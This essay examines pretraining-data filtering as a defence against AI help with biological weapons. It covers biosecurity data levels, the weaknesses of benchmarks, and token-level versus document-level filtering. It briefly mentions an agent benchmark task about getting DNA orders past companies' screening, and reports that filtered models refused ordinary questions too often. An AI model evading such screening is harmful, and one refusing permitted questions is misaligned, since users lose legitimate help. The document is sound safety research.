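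The proposal has five Biosecurity Data Levels. Most biological data would be at level 0 and unrestricted. Level 1 covers sequences and protein structures from viruses that infect eukaryotes. Level 2 covers data on traits such as host range in virus families that could cause pandemics in animals. Level 3 covers data on traits such as transmissibility and immune evasion in families likely to infect humans. Level 4 covers variants in which such traits are stronger than in known natural strains.

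Controls would tighten with each level. Users of level 1 data would need managed access, and at the top two levels researchers would run their analyses inside a secure computing environment. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant outbreak, because sharing data quickly matters more then.

A text filter built on this principle might keep descriptions of a virus and its disease but remove experimental results that link particular changes in the virus to greater danger. The closest category in WMDP-Bio is enhanced potential pandemic pathogens, which makes up 18% of the questions. Most of the literature on viral vectors for gene therapy would probably stay.

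Bloomfield and colleagues describe the levels as hypotheses that still need testing. They assume that a model mostly needs data on a dangerous trait to learn about that trait, but they point out that some models already predict how well a virus will grow and spread from sequences alone. If models can generalise that far, restricting only the top levels would achieve less, and the levels would need revision. They also criticise existing research rules as too vague for asking scientists what is "reasonably anticipated" to follow from an experiment, but they use the same phrase to define their own levels. They propose that an independent board do the difficult work of turning the definitions into objective rules.

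### What a narrower filter would change

Narrowing a filter's target reduces how much useful knowledge it removes on purpose. If a filter took out only material whose removal helps avoid a catastrophe, most papers on vaccines, antiviral drugs and gene therapy would remain, and their rarer facts would still appear often enough for a model to have a chance of learning them.

Narrowing the definition of threat data may barely reduce the loss from documents removed by mistake. In a corpus of 410 million documents, a filter that wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones discards about 4.1 million of them, whether the definition covers 1% of the corpus or only 0.1%. To save much benign knowledge, the developer also needs a classifier that makes fewer mistakes.

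A classifier would probably make these mistakes mostly on virology papers, because many of those that a narrower definition treats as harmless still share most of their vocabulary with the remaining targets. More expensive classifiers might tell the two apart, especially if experts labelled papers from both sides of the line, but nobody has published a trained model that shows how much benign capability this would preserve. Marshall and colleagues say that only a tiny fraction of biological knowledge is dangerous enough to restrict, but their diagram of that fraction is conceptual, and they don't estimate how many documents in a pretraining corpus it would cover.

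A narrow filter would also need a different test. If it worked perfectly, the model would keep its knowledge of vectors and basic virology, so its WMDP-Bio score might barely drop, and the filter would fail by the standard of the 2025 experiments. But the model's score on withheld questions like the 122 that Li and colleagues set aside should drop sharply. WMDP-Bio is a reasonable stand-in for such questions because scores on the two are correlated, and a narrow filter would have to break that correlation to work.

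BioTIER can't yet fill this gap because it records whether a model gives a substantive answer, not whether the answer is correct. A filtered model that confidently invents a useless procedure would still count as failing to refuse. Marshall and colleagues plan to add scores for answer quality. A developer could then compare a narrowly filtered model with an otherwise identical unfiltered one on the restricted prompts, and use the related-biology prompts to check whether the filter had preserved capability in ordinary virology.

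## What multiple-choice scores miss about expert biology

A test on the right subjects can still fail to show how much filtering reduces a model's usefulness to a virologist or a doctor. The score may barely change because the model can guess many of the answers, or because the test has too few questions to reveal a small loss. The questions may also be too easy to require specialist knowledge, or so hard that even the unfiltered model fails them. The benign tests in the 2025 experiments were susceptible to all of these problems. Newer tests of laboratory and clinical skill avoid some of them, but nobody appears to have published results on those tests for a filtered language model and an otherwise identical unfiltered one.

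### Answers a model can guess

O'Brien and colleagues measured how much of WMDP-Bio a model can answer without seeing the questions. They gave three open models (Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Scout and OLMo 2 32B) only the four answer options for each of 1,273 questions. The models scored between 50% and 55%, about twice the 25% expected from random guessing. All three answered 405 questions correctly, almost a third of the test. Length is one clue, since always choosing the longest option scores 46%.

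Questions that models can guess from clues make the loss from filtering look smaller, because the filtered and unfiltered models can both still guess them. Suppose each model can answer 30 out of 100 questions from clues alone. If filtering lowers accuracy on the other 70 by 10 percentage points, the overall score falls by only 7 points.

The team's first remedy was to drop the 405 questions, which left the 868 "robust" questions behind its main multiple-choice results. It also published scores for the questions it dropped:

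| Model | All 1,273 questions | 405 guessable questions | 868 robust questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% |
| Strong filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% |
| Weak filter | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% |

Scores on the guessable questions fell by 24 points with the strong filter and 17 with the weak one, more than on the robust questions, so guessing evidently draws on biological knowledge too. For example, one of the dropped questions is about what the influenza virus's polymerase does, and only one of the four options describes something the enzyme does. A model with this knowledge can pick the right option without seeing the question. Dropping the guessable questions therefore removes some tests of biological knowledge along with the questions that can be answered without it.

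The second remedy was the cloze test. The model sees the question without any options, and the evaluation software calculates the probability the model assigns to each of the four answers, adjusted for length. The answer with the highest adjusted probability counts as the model's choice. This stops the model from comparing the options, but it doesn't work for questions with answers such as "all of the above", so the team left out 197 questions and kept 1,076.

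A cloze score probably depends on how a model tends to phrase things as well as on what it knows. Google's Gemma 3 4B beat the team's unfiltered model by 9 points on the robust questions, but the two scored almost the same on the cloze version, at 36.2% and 36.3%.

The team used these remedies only on the target test and ran MMLU with standard settings, so some of the benign score may come from clues that a filtered model can use as well as an unfiltered one.

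Several newer expert tests use a format that is much harder to guess. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) includes results on three of them. Each question lists four to ten statements, and the model has to select all the correct ones and no others. Four statements allow 15 possible selections and ten allow 1,023, so a blind guess is right between about 0.1% and 7% of the time.

### Too few questions to reveal a small loss

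High-school and college biology, the closest thing to a measure of adjacent knowledge in the EleutherAI experiment, make up about 450 of MMLU's questions. For an accuracy p measured on n questions, the standard error is:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

On a 450-question test, a score of 50% has a standard error of about 2.4 points. The difference between two models' scores includes the errors of both, so its standard error is 2.4 × √2, or about 3.3 points. A difference usually has to be about twice its standard error to count as significant, so a loss of up to 6.5 points could not be distinguished from chance.

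Both twins answer the same questions, however, and that helps. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends comparing two models question by question instead of comparing their averages. Questions that both models get right, or both get wrong, reveal nothing about the difference between them. Only the questions on which they disagree matter:

standard error of the difference ≈ √(b + c) ÷ n

Here b is the number of questions that only the unfiltered model gets right, and c is the number that only the filtered model gets right. Suppose b is 50 and c is 40 on a 450-question test. The filtered model gets 10 fewer questions right, a loss of 2.2 percentage points, with a standard error of √90 ÷ 450, or 2.1 points.

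In this example, pairing lowers the smallest statistically significant loss from 6.5 points to about 4.1, which is still large. For a model scoring 50%, a real loss of 3 points would be 12% of its score above chance, and a test of this size would detect it only about 30% of the time.

These figures are probably optimistic. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research finding that typical evaluations report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. According to *evalci* (2026), a gap of 2 points is often within the noise even on a test with a few thousand questions. None of this includes the variation between training runs, which adding questions can't reduce.

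### Exams that stop at college level

A larger set of school and college questions would measure knowledge at that level more precisely, but few exam writers would include the rare facts that filtering puts most at risk. For instance, after Li and colleagues' unlearning, one model had lost its knowledge of virology but still knew college biology.

The format of a question can matter as much as its subject. *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) rebuilds LAB-Bench, an earlier set of biology research tasks. The original was multiple-choice and often gave the model the exact figure or DNA sequence it needed. In the new version, models write their own answers and often have to find the information in a full paper, a file or a database. It tests broadly the same skills, but accuracy fell by 26 to 46 points, depending on the model and the type of task. Most of the newer models' success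 on the old questions evidently didn't carry over to tasks closer to a biologist's daily work.

A filtered model might therefore recognise the right answer among four options but fail to produce it without them. Recognition needs only a faint memory of a fact, which is probably what a model would have if it had seen the fact three times in training instead of thirty. This is a guess about filtering, since Laurent and colleagues didn't test filtered models.

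### Models too weak to show a loss

Giving the existing filtered models harder tests wouldn't solve the problem, because those models know too little expert biology. For example, a harder test might require a model to select every correct statement in a question. If the question has seven statements and the model judges each one correctly with the same probability, independently of the others, its chance of getting the whole question right is that probability to the seventh power.

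- A strong model that judges 90% of statements correctly gets 48% of the questions right. If filtering lowers the 90% to 88%, its score falls to 41%, a loss of 7 points.
- A weak model that judges 65% of statements correctly gets only 4.9% of the questions right. If filtering lowers the 65% to 63%, its score falls to 3.9%, a loss of 1 point.

The filter did the same damage to both models' judgement, but the weak model scored only one question lower on a 100-question test. The test's range is too narrow to show the full damage.

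Reflection AI found a floor effect of this kind in a trial with people. Twenty participants without scientific training each had five hours to plan a hazardous virology project on paper, using one of two models, Beam or Kimi K3. A specialist scored the plans. Seventeen participants scored zero, and one participant earned about 85% of one group's points. Beam's group did worse on average, but there were so many zeros that the trial could hardly distinguish between the models. Marshall and colleagues describe a similar problem in a randomised trial of laboratory work with mid-2025 models, where so many people failed to finish the procedures, with or without a model's help, that the trial lost statistical power.

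A test can also be too easy for a strong model. If the filtered and unfiltered models both score 98%, the filtered one may still have lost knowledge that the questions didn't test. A comparison is most informative when the unfiltered model gets about half the tasks right. On expert biology tasks, small models were far below that level in 2025, and some of the best open models reached it in 2026.

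### Tests of laboratory skill

SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) covers practical problems, such as working out why an experiment failed. The questions often depend on know-how that virologists pick up at the bench and rarely write down. The test's July 2026 release has 279 questions, 107 of which can be answered without an image. According to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on VCT questions in their own sub-areas.

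The scoring partly explains that low figure. Someone who judges each of seven statements correctly 80% of the time gets all seven right on only 21% of questions. A model that beats the experts on VCT isn't necessarily a better virologist, but small changes in its knowledge can show up in its score, and comparing twin models requires that sensitivity.

Reflection AI gave VCT's text questions and three other SecureBio tests to Beam and 12 other open-weight models. The human reference for VCT is the experts' accuracy on the same text questions. The references for the other tests come from SecureBio, which describes them as scores above the median or average expert.

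| Test | Content and format | Human reference | Beam | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 200 questions on routine laboratory work; select every correct statement | 33% | 48.5% | 59.3% (Kimi K3) |
| World-Class Biology | 96 research problems; free response | 14% | 37.9% | 47.9% (Kimi K3) |
| VCT, text questions | 107 questions on virology methods; select every correct statement | 21.1% | 52.0% | 56.4% (GLM-5.2) |
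| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 100 questions on laboratory work with dangerous pathogens; select every correct statement | 31% | 61.0% | 61.0% (Beam) |

Beam came eighth of 13 on molecular biology but first on human pathogens. The tests are small, and only one point separated the top five models on human pathogens, so the exact order means little. But Kimi K3 led Beam by almost 11 points on molecular biology and still trailed it slightly on VCT. Strength in general laboratory biology seems to be at best a rough guide to strength in a related specialised field.

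All 13 models scored at least 48.3% on human pathogens, including gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI trained on filtered data. That rules out near-total ignorance of the subject, but with no unfiltered version to compare, nobody can tell whether gpt-oss-120b would have scored 50% or 65% without the filtering.

Refusals also complicate these scores. On the three tests that require selecting statements, a refusal counts as a wrong answer. On World-Class Biology, Reflection AI counted refusals separately, and Beam refused 4.9% of the time. Leaving out the refusals raised its accuracy from 37.9% to 39.8%. This 1.9-point change doesn't reflect a difference in knowledge, but it is about as large as the losses that filtering may cause.

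LABBench2 is closer to a test of everyday usefulness. It has 1,912 tasks, including 125 on faulty laboratory procedures. For these, a specialist takes a real, sometimes unpublished, procedure and introduces an error that would clearly spoil the result, such as a wrong incubation temperature. The model reads about the bad result and must name the error that caused it. In another 14 tasks, the model designs a complete cloning experiment, with all the DNA, enzymes and steps, and software simulates the design to check whether it would produce the right molecule. Before LABBench2, OpenAI had made free-response versions of the original LAB-Bench questions on procedures.

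Laurent and colleagues tested leading models from late 2025 and early 2026, including Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 Pro. Web search and running code helped the models a great deal on some tasks, but even with tools they struggled to find specific records in scientific databases. Filtering might do little harm to a model that can look things up, so it matters whether a test allows lookups.

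### Tests of clinical skill

HealthBench, on which gpt-oss-120b came close to OpenAI's o3, scores replies in more detail than any exam. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), 262 physicians wrote 48,562 scoring criteria for HealthBench's 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. GPT-4.1 then checks each reply against the criteria. HealthBench Hard contains the hardest cases for models. *A rubric-based controlled comparison of frontier language models* (2026) reports that frontier models score 32% on it, which leaves room to detect a loss of capability.

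A broad health benchmark could obscure the effect of filtering because most questions about health have nothing to do with viruses or immunity. If one conversation in 20 depended on knowledge near the filtered material, a drop of 20 points on those conversations would lower the overall score by only one point. Separate scores for infection and immunity would be more useful.

*InclusionMed* (2026) describes two more specialised successors. HealthBench Professional has 525 cases based on clinicians' questions, and its scoring corrects for reply length because automated graders can give longer replies better marks. PhysicianBench has 100 cases in 21 specialties, with 670 checkpoints in total. In each case, the model looks up a patient's electronic record, orders what the patient needs and documents its reasoning. The model passes a case only if it passes every checkpoint in it. Both tests are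 closer to a doctor's work than MMLU's medical questions, but they spread a small number of cases over all of medicine.

### Which tests measure dual-use skill

A lower score on some of these tests could be a loss of benign capability or the result the developer wanted. Marshall and colleagues describe VCT as a test of help with dual-use virology methods. Biosecurity experts chose the pathogens in the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test for their potential as weapons. If a filter lowered the score on either test, part of the drop could be a loss of legitimate virology knowledge, as with WMDP-Bio.

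ABC-Bench, SecureBio's test for agents (models that use software tools to work through many-step tasks), mixes legitimate and dangerous skills even more. One task has the agent divide a DNA sequence into pieces that a company could make and a laboratory could join together. Molecular biologists do this all the time, but it could also help someone build a pathogen. Another task measures whether an agent can get a sequence past the checks that DNA companies run on orders. Hardly anyone needs that skill for legitimate work, so a lower score there isn't a loss of benign capability.

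Each of these two tasks has only ten DNA sequences. On the first, 11 of the 13 models solved all ten at least once in three attempts, and three models never failed, so their scores cannot improve. Ten sequences are enough to show that many open models can do the task, but far too few to measure a small loss of capability.

General laboratory biology, clinical cases and the procedures in LABBench2 are better places to look for losses in benign capability. Marshall and colleagues make a similar distinction when they describe LAB-Bench as a measure of scientific usefulness and not only of risk.

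### The missing comparison

No one seems to have published a comparison of a filtered language model and its unfiltered counterpart on VCT, LAB-Bench, HealthBench or the agentic tests, although a company may have unpublished results. Rathi and Radford graded free-text answers from small models trained without medical documents, but their filter targeted medicine, so the loss they measured there was intended. The closest comparison outside language models is *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, which compares models of several sizes trained on protein data with different levels of filtering.

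Well-controlled public comparisons therefore exist only for easy tests, while the public results on expert tests lack a control. Running the newer tests on EleutherAI's models would take little compute, but the unfiltered model would probably score too low for the result to mean much.

### A comparison that could detect a 3-point loss

A better experiment would start with two strong models that differ only in whether their pretraining data was filtered. The unfiltered model should earn about half the points on expert tasks. Both models should get the same post-training, including refusal training. The developer should also repeat at least the unfiltered model's annealing stage to see how much scores vary by chance. If the two unfiltered versions differ by 2 points, a 3-point gap between the filtered and unfiltered models is weak evidence of damage. *A Calibrated Instrument* takes the same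 precaution by including a comparison in which the true difference is known to be zero.

Specialists would write the tasks from their own work. Some possible examples:

- Vaccinology: plan a comparison of two doses of an existing flu vaccine in older adults, including which immune responses to measure and when.
- Infectious-disease care: adjust treatment for a patient with a drug-resistant bloodstream infection and failing kidneys.
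- Gene therapy: plan how to test patients for existing antibodies to the virus that delivers a treatment, and decide which results should exclude them.
- Immunology: find the mistake in a cell-staining procedure that gave an implausible result.

All of these fall within the knowledge that BioTIER would leave open to everyone, so any loss is clearly a loss of benign capability. The team can use a third model to choose tasks of suitable difficulty. It should not select tasks by keeping those that the unfiltered model got right, because luck plays a part in those successes and the filtered model would then look worse than it is.

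Before seeing any answers, the specialists would write a scoring guide for each task, on a scale from 0 to 100. Two graders would then mark each answer without knowing which model wrote it. Even experts disagree a good deal about clinical answers. *A rubric-based controlled comparison* cites an agreement of 0.43 between clinicians in one study and 0.47 between clinicians and a panel of models, where 1 is perfect agreement.

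Using models to grade answers carries a risk here, because a grader that lacks the biology that filtering removes may not detect when an answer lacks it too. The panel that marked World-Class Biology for Reflection AI, for example, included gpt-oss-120b, whose training data OpenAI had filtered. A detailed scoring guide reduces this risk, and specialists could check a sample of the marks.

How many tasks this takes depends mostly on how much the twins' marks differ from one task to the next. For a paired comparison:

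number of tasks ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation ÷ loss)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to the usual 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real loss. The standard deviation is for the difference between the twins' marks on the same task. Nobody has measured it for filtered models, so estimating it would require a small pilot. If it were 30 points, detecting a 3-point loss would take about 7.85 × (30 ÷ 3)², or 785 tasks.

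Marking answers only as right or wrong would require more tasks. If one model succeeded and the other failed on a fifth of the tasks, the same calculation gives about 1,740. If each model received a different set of tasks, each set would need about 4,360.

With 785 tasks divided equally among the four fields, the experiment could detect an average loss of 3 points across the fields, but a loss within one field would have to be about 6 points to be detected. Finding a 3-point loss in gene therapy alone would take 785 gene-therapy tasks. The tasks also have to be independent. World-Class Biology's 96 questions come from 46 scenarios, and several questions about one scenario provide less information than the same number about different scenarios.

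Fewer tasks would be needed if each model answered every task several times. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that the randomness in a model's answers usually adds more noise than the choice of questions. If two-thirds of the variance in the example came from that randomness, collecting four answers per task from each model would reduce the number of tasks needed to about 390 but double the number of answers to grade. This would save work only if writing the extra tasks took more effort than grading the extra answers.

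The team should also decide beforehand what it would accept as evidence of no meaningful loss. Small or noisy experiments often find no significant difference, so that result alone isn't enough. A stricter rule would require the 95% confidence interval to exclude any loss of 3 points or more. If filtering caused no loss, an experiment with 785 tasks would meet that rule about 80% of the time.

Grading the answers is affordable compared with training. If two specialists grade each answer, two answers to each of 785 tasks require 3,140 gradings. At 15 minutes each, that is 785 hours of work, or roughly $118,000 at an assumed $150 an hour. Writing the tasks would add to that cost. O'Brien and colleagues paid $476,000 for their pretraining and report that creating the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000.

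The team could then repeat the experiment and give both models a literature search, since a filtered model can still use information in its prompt. If search eliminated the loss, the filter would barely affect a hospital whose system looks up current papers, but it would still affect a researcher running the same model offline.

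## Filtering tokens instead of documents

Anthropic, EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute all removed whole documents, including the harmless sentences in flagged papers. A filter could instead remove individual tokens and leave the rest of the paper in the corpus. In January 2026, Rathi and Radford tested this on models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They tried to remove knowledge of medicine while keeping knowledge of biology, as a stand-in for removing dangerous knowledge while keeping closely related legitimate science. For the same loss of medical knowledge, filtering tokens preserved more biology knowledge than filtering documents. The models still lost some biology knowledge, and another team's measurements suggest that this loss grows roughly in proportion to the amount of medical knowledge removed.

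### Why a document is a coarse unit

Rathi and Radford trained their models on FineWeb-Edu, a large collection of educational web pages. Their document classifier labelled 18% of the pages as medical, but only about half of the tokens on those pages were medical. If those pages were of average length, a document filter would remove about 18% of the corpus, and half of the removed text, about 9% of the corpus, would not be medical. A better document classifier wouldn't fix this, since the pages really are medical.

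A document filter also misses a lot of medical text. The token classifier found no medical tokens in only about 23% of documents, while 37% were more than a tenth medical. The document filter flagged 18% of documents, so at least 19% were more than a tenth medical and stayed in the corpus. A developer could catch more of these by lowering the threshold, but would then discard pages that are mostly about something else.

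Biothreat filters have the same problem. O'Brien and colleagues discarded a whole document if it contained a single flagged chunk, so one paragraph on how a virus becomes more transmissible could remove an entire review of livestock vaccines from the training data.

### Masking and removal

Rathi and Radford compared two ways of filtering tokens. The first, loss masking, leaves the text as it is but ignores the training signal from flagged tokens. If "retinopathy" is flagged, the model still sees the word when it predicts the rest of the sentence, but it isn't trained to predict the word itself. The second, removal, replaces each flagged token with a placeholder and also ignores the training signal at that position, so the model never sees the word.

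Masking does less damage to the surrounding text, because the harmless words keep their context. It also lets the model learn more of the knowledge that filtering is meant to remove. Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) had proposed a similar method for toxic text in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, because a model has to understand the masked words to predict what follows them. Their models became better at recognising toxic content without producing more of it. That result is good for toxicity but less so for a weapons protocol, which the developer doesn't want the model to understand.

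Medical knowledge was also harder to relearn after token filtering than after document filtering. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their filtered models on medical papers until they predicted such papers as well as the unfiltered model did. The 1.8-billion-parameter models needed about twice as much text after token masking as after document filtering, and almost nine times as much after token removal.

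### Labelling individual tokens

A keyword list can't label tokens reliably. The word "virus" can belong to medicine or computer security depending on the words around it, and the phrase "insert the catheter" is medical even though "insert" and "the" are not medical on their own.

To get labelled examples, Rathi and Radford used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable topic. Theirs was one that Google researchers had trained on Gemma 2 9B, an open model. They used Claude models to describe each feature and classify it as medical or not, which gave about 600 medical features. They labelled a token as medical if it activated at least two of these features very strongly, then spread the label to neighbouring tokens that activated any of them at all.

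Running a 9-billion-parameter model over a whole pretraining corpus would have taken too much compute, so Rathi and Radford used the method on 128,000 documents and trained a much smaller classifier on 8.2 million of the resulting token labels. The classifier combines a model that reads left to right with one that reads right to left, so it can use the words on both sides of a token. It reached an F1 of 0.89 on web text, compared with 0.81 for a classifier built on ModernBERT-Large, the model that O'Brien and colleagues had fine-tuned for their biothreat filter.

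The final classifier still disagreed with the autoencoder's labels on about 11% of tokens, and the labels themselves contained mistakes. Random labelling errors weaken a filter considerably, but classifiers trained on labels for whole sentences or documents and then applied to single tokens produced only slightly worse filters. This is encouraging for filtering biological weapons data, because a small model's autoencoder may have no features fine enough to separate dangerous virology from the rest of virology.

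### Equal losses of medicine

A token filter and a document filter are hard to compare at a single setting because one will usually have removed more medical knowledge than the other. Rathi and Radford therefore trained 521-million-parameter models at a range of filtering thresholds and compared the resulting curves. For any given loss of medical knowledge, the token-filtered models predicted biology text better than the document-filtered ones.

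One would expect this from the document counts. A page on cell division might include two sentences on chemotherapy. The token filter removes those sentences and keeps the explanation of how cells divide, so the model trains on the biology more often and is more likely to learn it.

Lowering the threshold still makes models worse at predicting non-medical text. Rathi and Radford found this when they masked a growing share of tokens in a further set of models of up to 521 million parameters. Prediction of both medical and non-medical text got worse, but larger models lost less non-medical ability relative to the medical ability they lost. They think this is because an aggressive filter removes nearly all the medical text but only most of the other text, and a large model can learn the non-medical material from what remains.

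That argument works best for common knowledge. Of all non-medical text, an aggressive filter most thoroughly removes the biology that shares vocabulary with medicine.

### Compute slowdown

Rathi and Radford measured the effect of filtering mainly by compute slowdown. The calculation starts from a series of unfiltered models of increasing size, whose loss on medical text falls steadily as training compute grows. In an invented example, each tenfold increase in compute reduces the loss by a fifth:

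| Training compute (units) | Unfiltered model's loss on medical text |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 3.20 |
| 100 | 2.56 |
| 1,000 | 2.05 |

Suppose a filtered model trained with 1,000 units has a loss of 3.20 on the same text. An unfiltered model reaches that loss with 10 units, so the slowdown is 1,000 ÷ 10, or 100.

For the 1.8-billion-parameter models, the slowdown on medical text was about 30-fold with document filtering and about 7,000-fold with token removal. The slowdown also grew with model size. When Rathi and Radford started filtering only after the first 40% of the training run, it was about ten times less effective.

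These slowdowns are easier to picture as model sizes. If training text grows in proportion to parameters, compute grows with the square of the parameter count. A slowdown of 30 then means the filtered model predicts medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 330 million parameters. A slowdown of 7,000 corresponds to about 22 million parameters, well below the smallest models in the range, which have 61 million. The exact figure probably depends on how the curve continues below that size, so "thousands" may be a safer description than 7,000.

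Although the slowdown grew with model size, larger filtered models in Rathi and Radford's experiment still predicted medical text better than smaller filtered ones. They improved more slowly with size than unfiltered models did.

Both headline figures measure how well the filter removed its target. The slowdown on biology would measure the loss of benign capability, and a much smaller slowdown would matter there. In the example above, a slowdown of 2 raises the loss only from 2.05 to 2.19, but it would mean the developer had wasted half of the training compute for that subject. On a frontier training run, half the compute costs an enormous amount of money, even if few users would notice the difference in the model's answers.

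### Exams, answers and refusals

The filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams, MedMCQA and MedQA-USMLE, after training on 122,000 question-and-answer examples from other tests. On MMLU, filtering had no visible effect on subjects outside medicine and biology. Token filtering slightly lowered the biology score, which Rathi and Radford attribute to biology being close to the classifier's boundary. The token-filtered models did about as well as the document-filtered one on the subjects they were meant to keep, even though they had lost more medical knowledge. MMLU has only a few hundred biology questions, so it measures neither the slight drop nor the tie with document filtering very precisely.

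Free-text answers revealed much more about the loss of medical knowledge. Rathi and Radford trained the 1.8-billion-parameter models to chat, asked them common health questions and had Claude Sonnet 4 grade the replies. The token-filtered models gave factually correct replies about a tenth as often as the unfiltered model, and as little as a twentieth as often in one of the paper's comparisons. Document filtering did less damage. The grading was lenient in that a reply could count as correct without answering the question.

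One question was about how adults usually get botulism. The unfiltered model correctly named contaminated food and the bacterium responsible. The document-filtered model still connected the disease with food but named the wrong microbes. The model trained with masking attributed it to bullying and social media, and the one trained with removal described a disorder of cell division. Botulinum toxin is also a potential weapon, so a carelessly designed biothreat filter could remove the same food-safety advice.

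All the models answered general instructions about equally well, with at most a very slight decline after filtering. Neither set of questions tested biology, so the free-text results don't show how much benign biology capability the models lost.

Document filtering also impaired benign capability in a way that exam scores would not show. Rathi and Radford trained the chat models to refuse health questions and answer everything else. The model trained with token removal refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more general questions. The document-filtered model refused general questions almost as often as health questions. A developer who filters documents and then adds refusal training might therefore produce a model that refuses ordinary users' questions.

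In tests on models with 61 million parameters, token-filtered models were much worse than the unfiltered model at telling neurology papers from infectious-disease papers, and also worse than the document-filtered model. Rathi and Radford think token-filtered models learn to separate familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones but can't make finer distinctions among the unfamiliar ones. If so, a developer who filtered all of virology would find it hard to train the model to discuss vaccines while refusing questions about enhancing a virus.

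### Measuring the loss of biology

*DETER*, by Maria Glarou and Martin Jaggi, shows the loss of biology knowledge more clearly. They trained models with 113 million to 1.03 billion parameters, again filtering medicine out of FineWeb-Edu. Their document filter removed the most medical documents, which together contained 20% of all tokens. Their token filter applied the removal method to 15% of tokens, or 20% for the largest model. They measured the models' loss on the text of the correct answer rather than their accuracy. This loss can change even when a small model's accuracy stays near chance.

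The table shows how much each filter raised that loss compared with an unfiltered model of the same size. The last column is the biology figure divided by the medicine figure.

| Parameters | Filter | Medicine | Biology | Other MMLU subjects | Biology ÷ medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | Documents | +1.39 | +0.49 | +0.03 | 0.35 |
| 113 million | Tokens | +2.39 | +0.80 | +0.16 | 0.33 |
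| 224 million | Documents | +1.24 | +0.30 | −0.10 | 0.24 |
| 224 million | Tokens | +2.47 | +0.61 | −0.05 | 0.25 |
| 521 million | Documents | +1.37 | +0.40 | +0.01 | 0.29 |
| 521 million | Tokens | +2.61 | +0.72 | +0.12 | 0.28 |
| 1.03 billion | Documents | +1.27 | +0.44 | +0.03 | 0.35 |
| 1.03 billion | Tokens | +3.04 | +1.01 | +0.12 | 0.33 |

Both filters reduced capability in biology far more than in the other subjects. For the largest models, where the two filters removed equal shares of the corpus, the token filter reduced medical capability 2.4 times as much as the document filter by this measure, and biology capability 2.3 times as much. The loss in biology relative to the loss in medicine was therefore about the same for both filters.

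This doesn't contradict Rathi and Radford, who compared the filters at equal losses of medicine. A document filter would have to discard much more than 20% of the corpus to remove as much medicine as the token filter did, and the extra documents would be less medical and more likely to contain biology. But token filtering doesn't preserve more benign capability in every case. A developer who replaces a document filter with a token filter and removes the same share of text will probably get a model that knows less medicine and less biology. To keep more biology, the developer has to filter less aggressively than the token method allows.

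More worryingly, in another of their measurements, document filtering worsened performance on biology, which it was supposed to spare, more than on medicine, its target. At 113 million parameters, it raised the loss on abstracts from bioRxiv, an archive of biology papers, by 1.3 to 1.4 times as much as the loss on medical papers from PubMed. Loss on the remaining web text improved slightly, so a developer who checked only the general loss would have seen an improvement. The two archives differ in more than subject, and each model comes from a single training run, so I wouldn't rely on the exact ratio.

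### From medicine to biological weapons

Medicine is a convenient stand-in for biothreat knowledge because even a small model learns enough medicine for a loss of that knowledge to be noticeable. But the two subjects differ in ways that make it hard to apply the results to biothreat data.

The most awkward difference is that Rathi and Radford counted virology, immunology and medical genetics as medicine, so they tried to remove them. The biology they tried to keep was the study of cells, organisms and non-medical genetics. The experiment therefore shows that a filter can separate medicine from non-medical biology reasonably well, but not whether it can separate the enhancement of viruses from the rest of virology, which is the distinction that matters to a vaccine developer.

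That boundary is probably harder to label. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026), which proposes tagging hazardous sentences instead of deleting them, argues that dangerous and harmless knowledge in such fields share vocabulary, concepts and causal structure. For example, most steps in a laboratory protocol, such as warming cells to body temperature or spinning a tube in a centrifuge, appear in thousands of harmless papers, and only the combination may be dangerous. A token classifier can use the surrounding text to judge each step, but somebody still has to provide correctly labeled examples. Rathi and Radford themselves say that filtering is hard to get right for dual-use information.

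Biothreat material is also a far smaller target than medicine. Medicine made up 18% of Rathi and Radford's documents, while biothreat material seems to make up about 1% of web documents, even by O'Brien and colleagues' generous definition. Token filters therefore face the same false-positive problem as document filters. A classifier might catch 90% of target tokens and wrongly flag 5% of the others. If a fifth of all tokens are targets, 82% of the tokens it removes are targets. If only one token in 200 is a target, that share falls to 8%.

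Mistakenly removing single tokens may do less harm than mistakenly removing whole documents, because a model can still learn most of what a paper contains when one word in twenty is missing. But this depends on the errors being scattered, and a biothreat classifier would be more likely to repeatedly remove terms such as "capsid" and "receptor binding" from the same virology papers. The model could then lose those concepts almost as completely as if the papers had been removed.

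In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) filtered out virology, a target closer to biological threat data. Virology made up about 0.25% of the training text for their models with 800 million parameters and 1% for a series from 50 million to 5 billion. Performance on general text stayed close to that of models trained on everything, while the gap between filtered and unfiltered models on virology widened with scale. So the finding that filtering becomes more effective in larger models seems to hold when the target is a small share of the training text, at least relative to unfiltered models of the same size. The larger filtered models were still better at virology than the smaller filtered ones.

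But besides general material, the text they kept came only from cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialist code, none of which is as closely related to virology as immunology is. They also used collections already sorted by subject, so they avoided most of the difficulty of finding virology in a web corpus.

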